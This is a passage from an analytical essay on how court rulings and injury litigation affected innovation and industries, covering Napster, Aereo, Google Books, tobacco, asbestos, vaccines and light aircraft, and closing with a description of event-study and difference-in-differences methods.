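The evidence on investment is also weaker than either man suggests. Marks notes that media and entertainment companies received 4.6% of all US venture capital before the Grokster ruling and 7.1% afterwards, although venture capitalists had warned that a ruling against Grokster would do devastating harm. He adds that music companies alone received more than $1 billion in 2011 and 2012. In *Copyright and Innovation*, Carrier (2013) replies that the media and entertainment category is far too broad, since it includes televisions, games and sports facilities, and that 2011 and 2012 fall after the decade he was writing about. He is right on both points. The dollar figures Marks cites are also less impressive than the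 shares. They rose from $1.4 billion in 2004 to $2.0 billion in 2012, or about 4% a year.

But Carrier has no good investment series of his own to put in their place. His argument also has a serious timing problem, because the dot-com bubble burst in 2000, just as the Napster case came to court. Total US venture investment fell by roughly four-fifths between 2000 and 2003, so digital music would have lost most of its funding even if Napster had won. To isolate the effect of the ruling, someone would have to show that funding for digital music fell further, or recovered later, than funding for comparable internet businesses.

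Carrier's interviews are good evidence of how the labels and investors behaved. He sent every quotation to the person quoted, and 28 of the 31 confirmed them or suggested small corrections. The law review that published his article checked the other three against recordings. The most convincing testimony comes from label executives, who had little reason to invent stories about crippling start-ups. Founders are less reliable on causes, since they may prefer to blame a company's failure on a lawsuit rather than a bad product. Mass Law Blog's *Copyright and Innovation* (2012) suggested that interviewees might have been biased, though it still found the account believable. Readers cannot easily check for bias, because Carrier's article lists the interviewees without identifying who said what.

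The interviews cannot measure the size of the effect. Copyright Evidence's *Carrier (2012)*, an entry in a database of copyright research, classes the study as neither comparative nor international. Carrier did not interview founders in a field the ruling did not affect, or people who had built music services in countries where it did not apply. His subjects were also recalling events from up to twelve years earlier, and they knew how those events had turned out. Carrier acknowledges that he cannot list the products that never launched. *Innovation trumped by copyright law* (2012), a Rutgers press release, says that a Google Research Award funded the work. Google had an interest in weaker copyright liability, while Marks's employer had an interest in stronger liability.

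The ruling's effect is also hard to separate from that of the law behind it. In *Copyright and Innovation: Déjà Vu All Over Again* (2013), Randal Picker of the University of Chicago agrees that copyright affects which technologies succeed, but complains that Carrier says little about which copyright rules matter or how to write better ones. Carrier proposes changing the rules on statutory damages and personal liability. Congress wrote the damages rule before Napster existed, so start-ups would have faced it whoever won. The ruling made start-ups more likely to have to pay damages, and the form of the injunction may have mattered too. Jotwell reports that some interviewees accepted that Napster should lose but thought that requiring a perfect filter left no room for a digital music business.

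Some of the interviewees' claims were too strong. One said that iTunes was the only innovation in digital music in the ten years after the ruling, but Rhapsody was selling subscriptions from 2001, and the internet radio service Pandora opened in 2005. A more moderate claim is that licensed streaming came several years late. Spotify started in Europe in 2008 but reached the United States only in 2011, and negotiations with the labels caused much of that delay. A delay is also consistent with the founder's remark about being five years early and with label executives' accounts of their own tactics.

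A simpler view is that the technology merely changed owners. Apple was the main beneficiary. Its store sold 10 billion songs in its first seven years, and many of its customers had filled their first iPods with free downloads. The labels that had refused Napster ended up depending on Apple. This view explains where the money went, but it leaves out companies that might have competed with Apple and never got funding. The two accounts are compatible. Digital music probably arrived later than it would have if Napster had won, and under the control of a larger company, but nobody has measured how much later. Investment in digital music may well have fallen by more than a tenth for over a year, but the dot-com crash explains the early part of that fall at least as well.

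### Aereo

Aereo began offering local television over the internet in New York in 2012, for about $8 a month. American broadcasters send their signals free to anyone with an antenna, but cable companies have to pay to pass the same signals on to customers. Aereo wanted to avoid those fees, so it installed dime-sized antennas in its buildings and assigned one to each customer who was watching. When the customer chose a programme, that antenna picked it up, and Aereo's equipment made a separate copy and streamed it to that customer alone.

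Aereo gave each customer a separate antenna and copy only for legal reasons, since one large antenna would have been cheaper. Copyright owners control public performances of their work, but in 2008 a federal appeals court in New York had let the cable company Cablevision store recordings remotely for its subscribers, reasoning that a transmission from one copy to one customer is private. Aereo designed its system so that its streams would count as private too. Whether it owed the broadcasters anything depended on whether it was itself performing the programmes to the public or only renting customers the equipment to watch them.

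Aereo won in the trial and appeals courts. When the broadcasters asked the Supreme Court to take the case, Aereo did not object, because it had many other cases pending around the country, where its earlier wins were not binding, and it wanted a nationwide answer. On June 25, 2014, the Supreme Court ruled against Aereo six to three. As Schruers (2014) describes in *Symposium*, Justice Stephen Breyer wrote that Aereo had an "overwhelming likeness to the cable companies" that Congress had meant to regulate, and that the technical differences were irrelevant. The dissenting justices called this "guilt by resemblance".

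Aereo suspended its service three days after the ruling. Because the Court had likened it to a cable company, Aereo then asked for the licence that lets cable companies retransmit broadcasts for a fee set by law. Schruers had already suggested that this would be the logical result. The Copyright Office refused, a judge issued an injunction in October, and Aereo filed for bankruptcy in November 2014. Investors had put nearly $100 million into the company, and its assets sold for less than $2 million.

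The Supreme Court ruled in favour of cable companies in 1968 and again in 1974, allowing them to retransmit broadcasts without paying. In 1976 Congress replaced those rulings with a compulsory licence, under which cable companies could continue but had to pay. The outcome was the same as after Aereo's loss, in that anyone who wants to retransmit broadcast television has to pay for it, but the cable companies survived and Aereo did not.

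Licensed alternatives to Aereo appeared quickly. CBS, one of the broadcasters that had sued, launched its own streaming service with live local stations in October 2014. Dish, a satellite television company, opened Sling TV in February 2015. Google followed with YouTube TV in 2017 and said in February 2024 that the service had more than 8 million subscribers.

These services would probably have appeared even if Aereo had won, since Dish had obtained internet rights to Disney's channels in March 2014, three months before the ruling. The ruling did change the price and the choice of supplier. YouTube TV cost $35 a month when it launched and $82.99 by 2025, about ten times what Aereo charged, although it carries far more channels. Locast, a non-profit that streamed local stations and asked for donations, offered something closer to Aereo's product but closed in 2021 after a judge ruled against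 it.

The industry's larger fear was about cloud computing, in which customers store data and run software on a provider's remote machines. If Aereo was performing television programmes by streaming a customer's own copy, a company that stored a customer's films or music might be doing the same. Schruers expected investors to move money away from anything a judge might see as a performance. He thought basic cloud storage was safe, because the Court had said that sending people content they already own or possess is not a performance to the public. But he worried about services that host communications equipment remotely, and he thought "don't look like cable" was a poor guide for engineers. He worked for a technology trade association that had supported Aereo, one of its members, in court.

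The harm he feared does not appear in the figures. Revenue at Amazon's cloud business, the largest in the world, grew by 49% in 2014 and 70% in 2015. Cloud computing might have grown faster without the ruling, and a small start-up in remote media could have struggled to raise money without affecting Amazon's total. Most cloud revenue also comes from renting computers to businesses, which the ruling barely affected. But there is no sign of a 10% fall in cloud investment, which would have been visible.

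The opinion's narrowness probably helped. The majority said it did not want to endanger other technologies and tied its reasoning closely to cable television, so few companies had the same legal problem as Aereo. Napster's rivals were much more exposed because most of them depended on copying the same labels' songs.

### Google Books

Google began scanning the collections of large university libraries in 2004. Anyone could search the full text of the scanned books, but for books still in copyright Google showed only snippets, a few lines around the search term. The Authors Guild and several publishers sued in 2005, arguing that Google had copied whole books without permission and that showing only a little of each did not excuse the copying. Google argued that the copying was fair use.

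In October 2008 the two sides tried to avoid a ruling by announcing a settlement, which Samuelson describes. Google would pay $60 for each book and get the right to sell subscriptions to the scanned books. It would keep 37% of the income and pay the other 63% to a new registry, which would distribute it to copyright owners. The settlement would cover every owner who did not opt out, including owners nobody could find. Google would therefore have had a legal way to sell millions of out-of-print books, while a competitor would have had to be sued first to get the same right.

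Judge Denny Chin refused to approve a revised Google Books settlement in March 2011. He thought it went far beyond the dispute over scanning and snippets and would reward Google for copying without permission. With no settlement, he had to decide the fair use question. He ruled for Google in November 2013, and the appeals court agreed in October 2015. It found that a searchable index has a very different purpose from the books it covers, and that snippets tell readers which books mention a subject without replacing those books.

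Google paid the authors no damages and kept its book search tool, which Samuelson notes everyone was already using by the time the courts ruled. But scanning had slowed by 2012, before Google won in court, and it did not return to its old speed afterward. Google's planned subscription library never opened. The Copyright Office later proposed a collective licence to achieve the same aim, and most of the responses it received were negative.

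Several things may have reduced Google's interest in the project. Google had already scanned much of what its partner libraries would lend, and seven years of litigation had made the project unpopular with authors. The rejection of the settlement also removed the main way to earn money from the scans. Google's e-book shop, opened in 2010, sold recent titles under ordinary agreements with publishers, which covered the profitable part of the market and left the old books as an expensive search index.

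The Google Books ruling gave a clear legal basis to anyone who wanted to scan books for search or research. HathiTrust, a digital library run by universities, won a similar case. But few companies began scanning books on a large scale. Scanning is slow and expensive, and the ruling let Google show snippets, not sell the books. The limits of the ruling were clear when publishers later sued the Internet Archive, a non-profit library that lent out whole scanned books, and won.

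### Why a win that changes little matters

Napster and Aereo closed because courts stopped them. The wider effects of such rulings are harder to measure. If funding for music start-ups falls after a loss, someone who looks only at losses cannot tell how much of the fall would have happened anyway.

Google had the money, the scans and a court ruling in its favour, but Google Books still became much smaller than its supporters had hoped. If Google had lost in 2013, many people would now blame the ruling for the lack of a universal digital library, citing the slower scanning and the missing subscription service. Scanning slowed and the subscription service never appeared even though Google won.

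Google Books is only one win, which is too few for a base rate, and the comparison is not clean because a court also rejected the project's settlement. That rejection probably shaped the project more than the fair use rulings did. It did not require Google to stop or pay for anything, so it was not an ordinary legal loss, but Google did lose a business it wanted to start. The case suggests that legal permission does not guarantee a company will build something, and that the decision that changes a project may attract less attention than the final ruling on the merits.

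### Delay, new owners and the need for a seller

The Napster and Aereo rulings did most of their direct damage to the losing companies and their investors. Customers got partial legal substitutes sooner than one might expect from the scale of the defeats. Apple's music store opened 21 months after Napster closed, and CBS began streaming less than four months after Aereo did. Spotify, the nearest legal equivalent of Napster, offered almost any song on demand at little or no cost, but it did not arrive until a decade after Napster closed.

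The new sellers were bigger, and they depended on the copyright owners' consent. Apple, Dish and Google could afford large advances or offer something in return, which a start-up usually could not. The owners could also decide when to grant a licence, and Carrier's interviews show that labels used that power to hold services back. Music and television still moved online, as they had begun to do before the rulings. The courts had more influence on when that happened and who profited than on whether it happened.

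Google Books fits this pattern only in part. Google kept control of its search tool and needed no licence for it. New books came back under licence in its shop, but old books didn't, as their owners were often impossible to find. Licences revived the other products because a few labels controlled most recorded music and the broadcasters controlled their own programmes, so they could sell the rights. After Chin rejected the settlement, nobody could sell the rights to a whole library.

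That condition matters for AI because Chhabria assumes in *Kadrey* that a company that loses can buy a licence. Samuelson doubts that anyone could license training data on the scale AI developers need. Music has organisations that collect payments for many owners, but most other kinds of work do not, and it is often unclear who owns material on the internet. She shares Lyons's worry about the cost of entry, and adds that established companies would be happy to see newcomers kept out.

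## What did injury lawsuits do to tobacco, asbestos, vaccines and light aircraft?

The record labels got a court to close Napster, but people who sue over an injury usually ask for money, because the harm has already happened. The product generally stays on sale during the case. Such suits threaten an industry through the size of the payouts and the number of other people who might sue. Four American industries faced these suits in the second half of the twentieth century. Cigarette makers agreed to pay by far the most and stayed profitable. Asbestos use and light aircraft production both fell by more than 90%, and two of the three companies selling the main whooping cough vaccine stopped supplying it.

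### Tobacco: four decades without paying

Smokers began to sue cigarette companies in 1954, soon after studies linked smoking to lung cancer. They filed around 800 claims over the next forty years, and the companies paid none of them. The companies refused to settle and made each case so long and expensive that it could ruin a lawyer who earned nothing unless the client won. When a case reached a jury, the companies argued that the smoker had known the risks and chosen to take them. From 1966 they could also point to the warning that federal law required on every pack.

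In June 1988 a federal jury in New Jersey awarded $400,000 to Antonio Cipollone, whose wife Rose had smoked for about forty years and died of lung cancer. It was the first jury to award damages for a smoker's death, and the press treated the verdict as a breakthrough, but the verdict was narrow. The jurors found Rose Cipollone 80% to blame and held only one company, Liggett, responsible, because its early advertising had implied its cigarettes were safe.

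An appeals court overturned the $400,000 award in 1990. Two years later the Supreme Court held that the federal warning law blocked claims that companies should have warned smokers more strongly after 1969, but left smokers free to sue for fraud or broken promises. The family could have tried again, but their lawyers had already spent several million dollars, and they dropped the case. Except in one case about asbestos in a cigarette filter, no tobacco company paid a smoker after losing a trial until 2001, when Brown & Williamson paid a Florida man about $1.1 million.

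The states avoided the argument that smokers were to blame for their own illnesses by suing over the states' own medical spending. Mississippi sued in 1994 to recover what it had spent treating sick smokers through Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes, and dozens of other states followed. Documents leaked from Brown & Williamson in 1994 helped the states by showing that executives had long privately accepted that nicotine was addictive.

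In March 1996 Liggett, by then a very small competitor, broke with the other tobacco companies and settled some of the suits. Over the next two days the others lost more than $7 billion in market value, while Liggett's parent gained $30 million. Investors evidently thought the weakest company's settlement had made the others more likely to pay.

In 1997 tobacco companies and the states agreed on a national deal worth $368.5 billion over 25 years, which would also have protected the companies from some future lawsuits. Only Congress could grant that protection. According to *Master Settlement Agreement (MSA) Spending and Tobacco Control Efforts*, senators' demands grew too large for the industry to accept, and the Senate defeated the plan in 1998. Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota had meanwhile settled separately for about $40 billion in total.

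On November 23, 1998, the four largest companies signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the other 46 states. They promised about $206 billion over 25 years, gave up billboards and most sponsorship, and agreed to publish internal documents. *Fighting Tobacco Smoking* puts the resulting archives at about 40 million pages. The states dropped their suits, but individual smokers could still sue. No court had ruled that the companies owed the states anything. Viscusi and Hersch, economists who have studied the agreement, say the states' claim to recover public spending relied on a more novel legal theory than an ordinary injury suit, so the states might well have lost at trial.

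### How the companies passed on the bill

Smokers, not shareholders, paid most of the $206 billion tobacco settlement. Each company's share of the annual payments depended on how many cigarettes it sold in the United States, so the settlement worked like a tax on every pack.

A charge on each pack acts like a tax and gives a company a reason to raise prices, which a fixed fine does not. If the states had demanded a fixed sum, a company already charging the most profitable price would have gained nothing by raising it, because it would have lost customers without reducing the fine. Its owners would have had to bear the cost. A charge on each pack makes every sale less profitable, so a company does better by selling fewer packs at a higher price. Its main rivals face the same charge on the same day, so it has little reason to fear that they will undercut it.

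Sloan, Mathews and Trogdon (2004), in *Impacts of the Master Settlement Agreement on the tobacco industry*, compared company accounts, share prices and cigarette sales before and after the agreement. In 1999 the agreement and four separate state settlements cost the companies $0.40 per pack. The price of a pack rose by $0.73, or 29.7%, mostly within a month of the signing. Companies also gave smokers an extra $0.09 per pack in coupons and promotions, so the net increase was $0.64, which was $0.24 more than the settlements cost them.

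Domestic sales fell in the same year from 452 billion cigarettes (22.6 billion packs) to 408 billion (20.4 billion packs). If the manufacturers kept the whole extra $0.24 a pack, they gained about $4.9 billion on the packs they still sold, but lost the profit on the 2.2 billion packs they no longer sold. They gained overall if their profit per pack before the settlement was less than about $2.20. It must have been far lower, because a pack sold for only about $2.46 in 1998, and that had to cover excise taxes, the shop's margin and the cost of making the cigarettes.

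Profits rose less than this sum suggests, partly because the companies spent some of the money competing with each other. Their advertising and promotional spending rose from $7.4 billion in 1998 to $11.4 billion in 2001, mostly through discounts. Sloan and colleagues found that profits from domestic sales recovered from a dip just before the settlement and ran above their earlier trend. Average profits for 1999–2002 were not clearly different from those for 1990–1998, though revenue was clearly higher.

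Tobacco companies could pass their lawsuit costs on to smokers because smokers are addicted and a few companies controlled the market. The net price rose by about 26% and sales fell by about 10%, which implies that each 1% increase in price reduced sales by less than 0.4%. This is probably an overestimate, since sales were already declining. In *Litigation and the Political Clout of the Tobacco Companies*, Sloan and Trogdon also attribute the price increases to the form of the payments and the structure of the market.

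A small company that had not signed the agreement could have sold cigarettes without the charge and taken customers from those that had. To prevent this, the agreement required companies outside it to put money into escrow accounts reserved for future lawsuits. This only partly worked, as price-conscious smokers moved to discount brands and the original four companies lost market share both to companies that stayed out and to others that joined later. Sloan and colleagues therefore warned that the effect over a decade or more might be less favourable to the big companies than the first four years had been. Viscusi and Hersch (2009), in *Tobacco Regulation through Litigation*, found no evident change in how concentrated the industry was.

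### Share prices and smoking

Tobacco shareholders did well after the settlement. According to Sloan and colleagues, $100 invested in tobacco companies at the start of 1999 was worth $162 by the end of 2002. The same sum invested in similar industries, such as food and beer, grew to $112, and in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, it shrank to $73. Tobacco shares had lagged behind those in similar industries before the settlement.

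Comparing tobacco shares with the S&P 500 makes the settlement look too favorable to cigarette companies, because technology shares collapsed in 2000 and people buy cigarettes in good times and bad. Food and beer companies are a fairer comparison, and tobacco shares still outperformed theirs by a wide margin. Sloan and colleagues acknowledge that tobacco shares might have risen even more without the litigation. The shares surged on the day of the agreement but fell below their earlier price the next day, which suggests that investors had already expected much of its content.

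The later gains most likely came because the companies knew what they would pay the states and no longer risked losing dozens of state trials. *Litigation and the value of tobacco companies* (Sloan, Trogdon and Mathews, 2005) tracked how tobacco share prices moved, relative to other companies' shares, when news about lawsuits arrived. The paper found that the cost of raising capital fell after the settlement because investors saw tobacco as less risky. Tobacco companies could therefore borrow and sell shares on better terms after losing their most expensive legal fight.

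The settlement reduced smoking. Cigarette sales were already declining, but by 2002 they had fallen to 390 billion, below the 1990s trend. States also raised their cigarette taxes. Using beer taxes as a comparison, Sloan and Trogdon estimate that these were about $0.10 per pack higher after the settlement than they would otherwise have been. Exports fell too, so they did not make up for the lost American sales. Companies were moving production abroad for cheaper labour, and some other countries were tightening their rules on smoking.

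E-cigarettes later sped up the decline in smoking without any comparable settlement. Adult smoking fell by an average of 0.3 percentage points a year from 2004 to 2012 and by 0.6 points a year from 2013 to 2019, after e-cigarettes had spread, according to *Do Tobacco Companies Have an Incentive to Promote “Harm Reduction” Products?*.

### The $145 billion verdict

In July 2000 a Florida jury ordered the leading cigarette companies to pay $145 billion in punitive damages to a class of sick smokers. Howard Engle, a pediatrician who smoked, had brought the case with several others in 1994. The award, for smokers in a single state, was about 70% of what the companies had promised 46 states over 25 years.

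A company that appeals normally has to post a bond for the full amount it owes, so that the winner can collect if the appeal fails. No cigarette company could have raised such a bond. Florida's legislature had anticipated this, and two months before the verdict it limited the bond for punitive damages to $100 million per company, which let the companies stay in business while they appealed.

An appeals court overturned the award in 2003. The Florida Supreme Court agreed in 2006 that it was excessive, and also held that smokers' circumstances differed too much for one class action to decide their claims. But it let class members sue individually and rely on some of the jury's findings, including that smoking causes lung cancer and that the companies had concealed information about its dangers. Thousands sued. In 2015 three companies settled about 400 of these cases in federal court for $100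 million, or roughly $250,000 per case.

The $145 billion verdict was still in force at the end of 2002, when the study by Sloan and colleagues ends. The study found that tobacco shares beat the market over 1999–2002, even though the companies formally owed more than they could pay for two and a half of those years. Investors seem to have expected the appeal to succeed. The verdict turned out to be less of a threat than the claims of 46 states, which demanded a sum the companies could realistically pay.

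### Asbestos: a landmark in the year of peak demand

Asbestos is a group of minerals made of strong, fireproof fibres, which builders and manufacturers used in insulation, floor tiles, cement pipe and brakes. Breathing in the fibres can cause asbestosis, a chronic lung disease, and several cancers, including mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen that usually kills within a year or two of diagnosis. The diseases typically appear 20 to 40 years after a worker's first exposure.

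The legal turning point was *Borel v. Fibreboard*, a suit by an insulation worker against the manufacturers of the asbestos products he handled. In 1973 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court in the South, upheld a finding of strict liability, meaning that a manufacturer owes damages for an unreasonably dangerous product even if it took care in making it. The court also held the defendants jointly liable, so a worker could collect the full amount from any of them. This made it worthwhile to sue even when some manufacturers had no money left.

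The claims did not follow automatically. Researchers at the think tank RAND, in a 2005 study, describe several further steps, each of which widened the group of people who could sue:

- Lawyers found documents showing that major manufacturers had known of the dangers since the 1930s.
- State courts and legislatures began counting the deadline for filing from the discovery of an illness, not from the first exposure decades earlier.
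- Law firms paid for mass medical screenings near workplaces and filed hundreds of claims at once, and manufacturers agreed to settle whole batches, weak claims included, because that was cheaper than fighting them.

More than 20,000 people had sued over asbestos by the early 1980s. Johns-Manville, the largest asbestos manufacturer, filed for bankruptcy in August 1982, while it was still profitable, because it expected tens of thousands more claims. By the end of 2002, about 730,000 people had filed claims, and companies and insurers had spent about $70 billion on them. About $30 billion of that reached the claimants, and the rest went to both sides' lawyers and other costs.

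The asbestos market shrank over the same period, but the timing makes it hard to attribute the decline to *Borel*. American asbestos use peaked at 803,000 tons in 1973, the year of the ruling, and fell to 14,600 tons by 2000, according to *Asbestos*, a US Geological Survey yearbook chapter (Flanagan, 2021). The government had started to regulate workplace exposure after a 1970 safety law, and the first federal ban on an asbestos product also came in 1973. Flanagan attributes the decline to both health concerns and liability, without separating their effects. Manufacturers could also switch to other materials, such as glass fibre and cellulose.

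Judging by other countries, American asbestos use would probably have collapsed even without lawsuits. Virta estimates in *Worldwide Asbestos Supply and Consumption Trends from 1900 through 2003* that world consumption in 2003 was about 45% of its 1980 level. Some of that fall came from the break-up of the Soviet Union, but Western European countries also abandoned asbestos with far less litigation, and the European Union banned it from 2005. The American collapse might have taken longer without lawsuits, since the United States did not ban imports of raw asbestos until 2024, when only one industry still used it. Flanagan (2026) estimates in the latest *Asbestos* summary that this industry, which makes chlorine and caustic soda, used 50 tons in 2025.

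The lawsuits had a much clearer effect on companies. RAND counts 73 asbestos-related bankruptcies up to mid-2004, and 36 of them came after the start of 2000, when the country was using less than 2% as much asbestos as at the peak. They came so late because asbestos diseases develop slowly and because some bankruptcies led to others. A bankruptcy filing halts lawsuits against the filer, so lawyers sought more money from the remaining defendants and looked for new ones. Plaintiffs eventually sued at least 8,400 companies and other organisations, in 75 of the 83 industries in the government's classification. Many of these defendants had only used asbestos or had it on their premises.

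A business could survive bankruptcy. Manville set up a trust to pay claimants, kept making building products, and became part of the investment group Berkshire Hathaway in 2001. But RAND cites an estimate that the asbestos bankruptcies eliminated 52,000 to 60,000 jobs.

### Vaccines: small profits and an unpredictable bill

Vaccine makers could raise prices without losing many customers because doctors recommended vaccines and most states required them for school, but two makers still left the market.

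In 1974, the Fifth Circuit upheld a $200,000 award against the drug company Wyeth to the family of a Texas baby who had caught polio after taking an oral vaccine. Wyeth had warned the clinic, but not the parents, about this rare risk. Two years later, insurers refused to cover a national swine flu vaccination campaign. Manufacturers would not supply the vaccine until Congress made the federal government the defendant in any lawsuits.

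The vaccine crisis of the 1980s concerned DTP, which protects against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. In 1982 a television documentary blamed its whooping cough component for brain damage in children. Parents filed one suit against DTP manufacturers in 1979 and 255 in 1986. Wyeth and Connaught stopped supplying the vaccine in 1984, which left Lederle as the only commercial supplier. Federal health officials asked doctors to postpone booster doses to save stocks for infants. In 1986 Lederle raised its price from $4.29 to $11.40 a dose and attributed $8 of the new price to liability.

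No single ruling explains these departures. The 1974 decision came a decade earlier, and the DTP suits came in a rush after the documentary. The departures also coincided with the insurance panic of the mid-1980s, which Ball blames on the liability system. Falling interest rates contributed to the panic, because insurers earned less from investing premiums and had to charge more. For a large drug company, DTP was a minor product with modest profits, and one lost case could wipe out much of a year's earnings from it. Leaving the market cost these companies little, as it did the chemical companies that stopped supplying implant makers.

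Many of the suits had a weak scientific basis. Later studies found no good evidence that the vaccine caused lasting brain damage, and geneticists have since traced some cases to a severe form of epilepsy caused by a genetic mutation. Lawsuits probably hastened the switch in the 1990s to a purified whooping cough vaccine with fewer side effects, although Japan had introduced one in 1981 for its own reasons. In Britain, where parents rarely sued, fear alone cut whooping cough vaccination from about 80% of children to about 30% during the 1970s. In the United States, lawsuits mostly reduced supply and raised prices, while school vaccination requirements kept up demand.

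Companies also left the vaccine business for reasons other than lawsuits. Twenty-six held US vaccine licences in 1967, and 17 did in 1980, before DTP suits became common. By 2004 only five supplied the main childhood vaccines, even though Congress had limited their liability in 1986. Mergers, strict manufacturing rules and the low prices the government paid explain much of this decline.

### Light aircraft: old planes and new prices

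Light aircraft manufacturing is the most obvious candidate for an industry that lawsuits destroyed. American manufacturers' shipments of small planes fell 95%, from about 18,000 in 1978 to 928 in 1994, according to *General Aviation* (2001), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. Cessna stopped making piston-engine planes, the kind most private pilots fly, in 1986, and Piper filed for bankruptcy in 1991. A chapter in the National Academies' *Product Liability and Innovation* (1994) calls the cost of liability a major contributor to the industry's near-disappearance and the biggest obstacle to rebuilding it.

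A plane can fly for decades, and manufacturers remained liable for a plane's whole life. Rodriguez (2005), in *Tort Reform & GARA*, reports that Cessna spent almost $25 million a year defending suits during the eight years when it made no piston planes, and that one suit concerned a 47-year-old plane. Another manufacturer, Beech, studied 203 crashes over four years. Federal investigators had not blamed a design or manufacturing fault for any of them, yet Beech spent an average of $530,000 defending each claim. Insurers withdrew, so the manufacturers had to cover the first $50 million or $100 million of each year's claims themselves.

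The best-known estimate is that liability cost manufacturers $70,000 to $100,000 for every light aircraft they built. GAO took this figure from the manufacturers, who gave it in 1987. The average new single-engine plane sold for about $112,000 in 1990, so the higher estimate would have left only about $12,000 to build it. The companies must have been dividing the liability costs of all their old planes by a very small number of new ones.

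The light aircraft industry's liability bill was $210 million in 1986. Manufacturers had been delivering roughly 2,500 planes a year in the middle of the decade, so the bill came to $84,000 per plane. If they had still been selling 18,000 a year, it would have been less than $12,000 per plane. Falling sales therefore raised the liability cost per plane, which raised prices and reduced sales further. This spiral made liability far more damaging than the $210 million alone suggests, but a drop in sales from some other cause may have started it.

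Most of the fall in deliveries came before Cessna left. AIN (2024), an aviation news site, reports that they dropped from nearly 18,000 in 1979 to about 2,500 in 1985. Those years included recessions in 1980 and 1981–82 and very high interest rates, which hurt sales of goods bought on credit. GAO's experts also blamed fuel and maintenance costs, the repeal of a tax credit for business investment, and a loss of interest in flying. The number of student pilots fell from about 150,000 in 1980 to 96,000 in 1994, although few students buy a new plane.

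Aircraft manufacturers could not pass lawsuit costs on to buyers as the cigarette companies did, because buyers could choose used planes. Thousands of planes from the 1970s were still flying, and their owners could sell them without adding these costs to the price. GAO notes that manufacturers had not offered important improvements in safety or technology, so buyers had little reason to pay more for a new plane. Others built their own planes from kits, and from 1989 to 1992 these outnumbered new factory-built planes among single-engine registrations.

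Cessna's chief executive wrote in a 1994 industry review that exposure to lawsuits was the sole reason the company had stopped production. He was campaigning for a change in the law, which Congress made that August. The General Aviation Revitalization Act bars most suits against the manufacturer once a small plane is more than 18 years old. What happened after it passed offers a test of his claim.

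Cessna did reopen its production lines, and GAO found that the industry's shipments tripled to 2,816 by 2000. One large manufacturer's open lawsuits had fallen from about 900 in the early 1980s to about 80. But the industry regained only about 11% of the annual shipments it had lost since 1978, even with a strong economy and new schemes that let businesses share the cost of a plane. Aviation Consumer's *The World According to GARA* describes promises that Cessna alone would build more than 2,000 new piston planes a year, but Cessna shipped about 3,000 in roughly the first five years after it resumed production. Supporters had hoped prices would fall, but the average new piston plane cost 25% more in 1999 than in 1994, after inflation. Manufacturers say this was partly because the newer models were more advanced.

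The recovery could have been weak even if lawsuits played a major part in the decline, because some pilots who gave up flying in the 1980s never came back, and workers and designers had moved on. GAO's experts, three of whom came from industry associations, rated the act as the most important cause of the recovery in manufacturing. Most plausibly, the recessions started the collapse, and liability deepened it and then kept manufacturers from returning when the economy improved. In this account, the damage came from hundreds of ordinary suits, many of which the manufacturers won, rather than from a landmark ruling.

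### How legislatures responded

Congress acted quickest for vaccines. The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act became law in November 1986, about two years after the shortage began. Parents now apply first to a federal compensation programme, which is funded by a tax on each dose and pays for listed injuries without proof that anyone was at fault. When the programme started in 1988, the tax on DTP was $4.56, so much of the cost of injuries stayed in the price. But manufacturers could predict a tax, and lawsuits against them soon dwindled. The tobacco settlement had a similar effect because it also replaced an unpredictable liability with a known charge on each unit sold.

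The aircraft makers waited nearly a decade for their law, and it offers crash victims much less. People whose plane is too old can still sue a careless mechanic or the owner, but they have no compensation fund. The act passed the Senate by 91 votes to 8 because, unusually, the people most likely to be hurt favoured it. A pilots' association told Congress that 92% of pilots supported it. Many thought that liability was making planes expensive and holding back safer designs. Rodriguez adds that a defect was unlikely to stay hidden for 18 years, because federal regulators already had to approve every design and required mechanics to inspect every plane once a year.

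Congress also made exceptions for people who had not accepted the bargain, such as those on the ground and patients on medical flights. A manufacturer loses its protection if it has hidden safety information from regulators, and a replacement part starts its own 18-year period.

For asbestos, Congress changed bankruptcy law in 1994 so that companies could follow Manville and move their claims into a trust, but it never replaced the lawsuits. The most ambitious bill, in 2005, proposed doing so with a $140 billion fund. The largest companies would have paid up to $27.5 million a year each for up to 30 years, according to the Congressional Research Service (2005). The bill faced a difficulty that RAND had found in an earlier version. Companies and insurers had to agree on how many people would fall ill and who would pay for them, and the government would not promise to cover a shortfall. Labour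 unions and many claimants' lawyers opposed a rival plan, which would have excluded people whose illness did not yet affect their daily lives. Neither plan became law, though some states, including Ohio and Texas, passed narrower limits.

The 1998 tobacco settlement gave state governments a reason to protect the companies they had sued for deceiving the public. In 2003 an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to pay $10.1 billion for misleading smokers about "light" cigarettes, and required a $12 billion bond to appeal. The company warned that it might have to file for bankruptcy and miss its next settlement payment to the states. Dozens of states asked the judge to reduce the bond. He did, and in 2005 the Illinois Supreme Court threw out the award.

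## What do studies that isolate one ruling find?

Aircraft and asbestos makers faced lawsuits at the same time as recessions, new safety rules and cheaper substitutes, so sales figures alone cannot show how much damage the lawsuits did. Economists have two standard ways to separate a ruling's effect from that of other events, but they have rarely applied them to a single court decision. The best-known results come from small fields such as remote video storage and diagnostic tests.

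### Event studies and difference-in-differences

An event study looks for unexpected moves in share prices. The researcher uses earlier prices, often a year of them, to estimate how a company's shares normally move with the market, and subtracts that prediction from what the shares did around the ruling:

abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here β measures how strongly the share follows the market, and α is its average drift. If β is 1.2, α is zero and the market rises 1% on the day of a ruling, the share should rise 1.2%. If the share falls 2% instead, the abnormal return is −3.2%. Averaging over many companies removes most of the effect of news that concerned only one of them.

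The method measures only the part of a ruling's effect that investors did not expect. If a defeat in court would cut a company's value from $100 million to $90 million, and investors think defeat is 80% likely, they will value the company at $92 million before the ruling. A defeat then removes only another $2 million, a fifth of the full $10 million loss. Most start-ups also have no share price to study.

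The market comparison can also be misleading. In an example from Brattle's *How Spillover Effects Can Skew AI Securities Class Actions* (2026), bad news for the chipmaker Intel can raise the shares of its rival AMD, and an industry index that contains AMD then makes Intel's loss look bigger than it was.

A difference-in-differences study compares the change in a group that the ruling affected with the change in a similar group that it did not:

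effect = (affected group after − affected group before) − (comparison group after − comparison group before)

Researchers use the change in the comparison group to estimate what would have happened to the affected group without the ruling. This assumes that the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. Nobody can observe that, so researchers usually check whether the trends matched before the ruling. The design works for start-ups because it can use any figure that exists for both groups.

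### The Cablevision ruling

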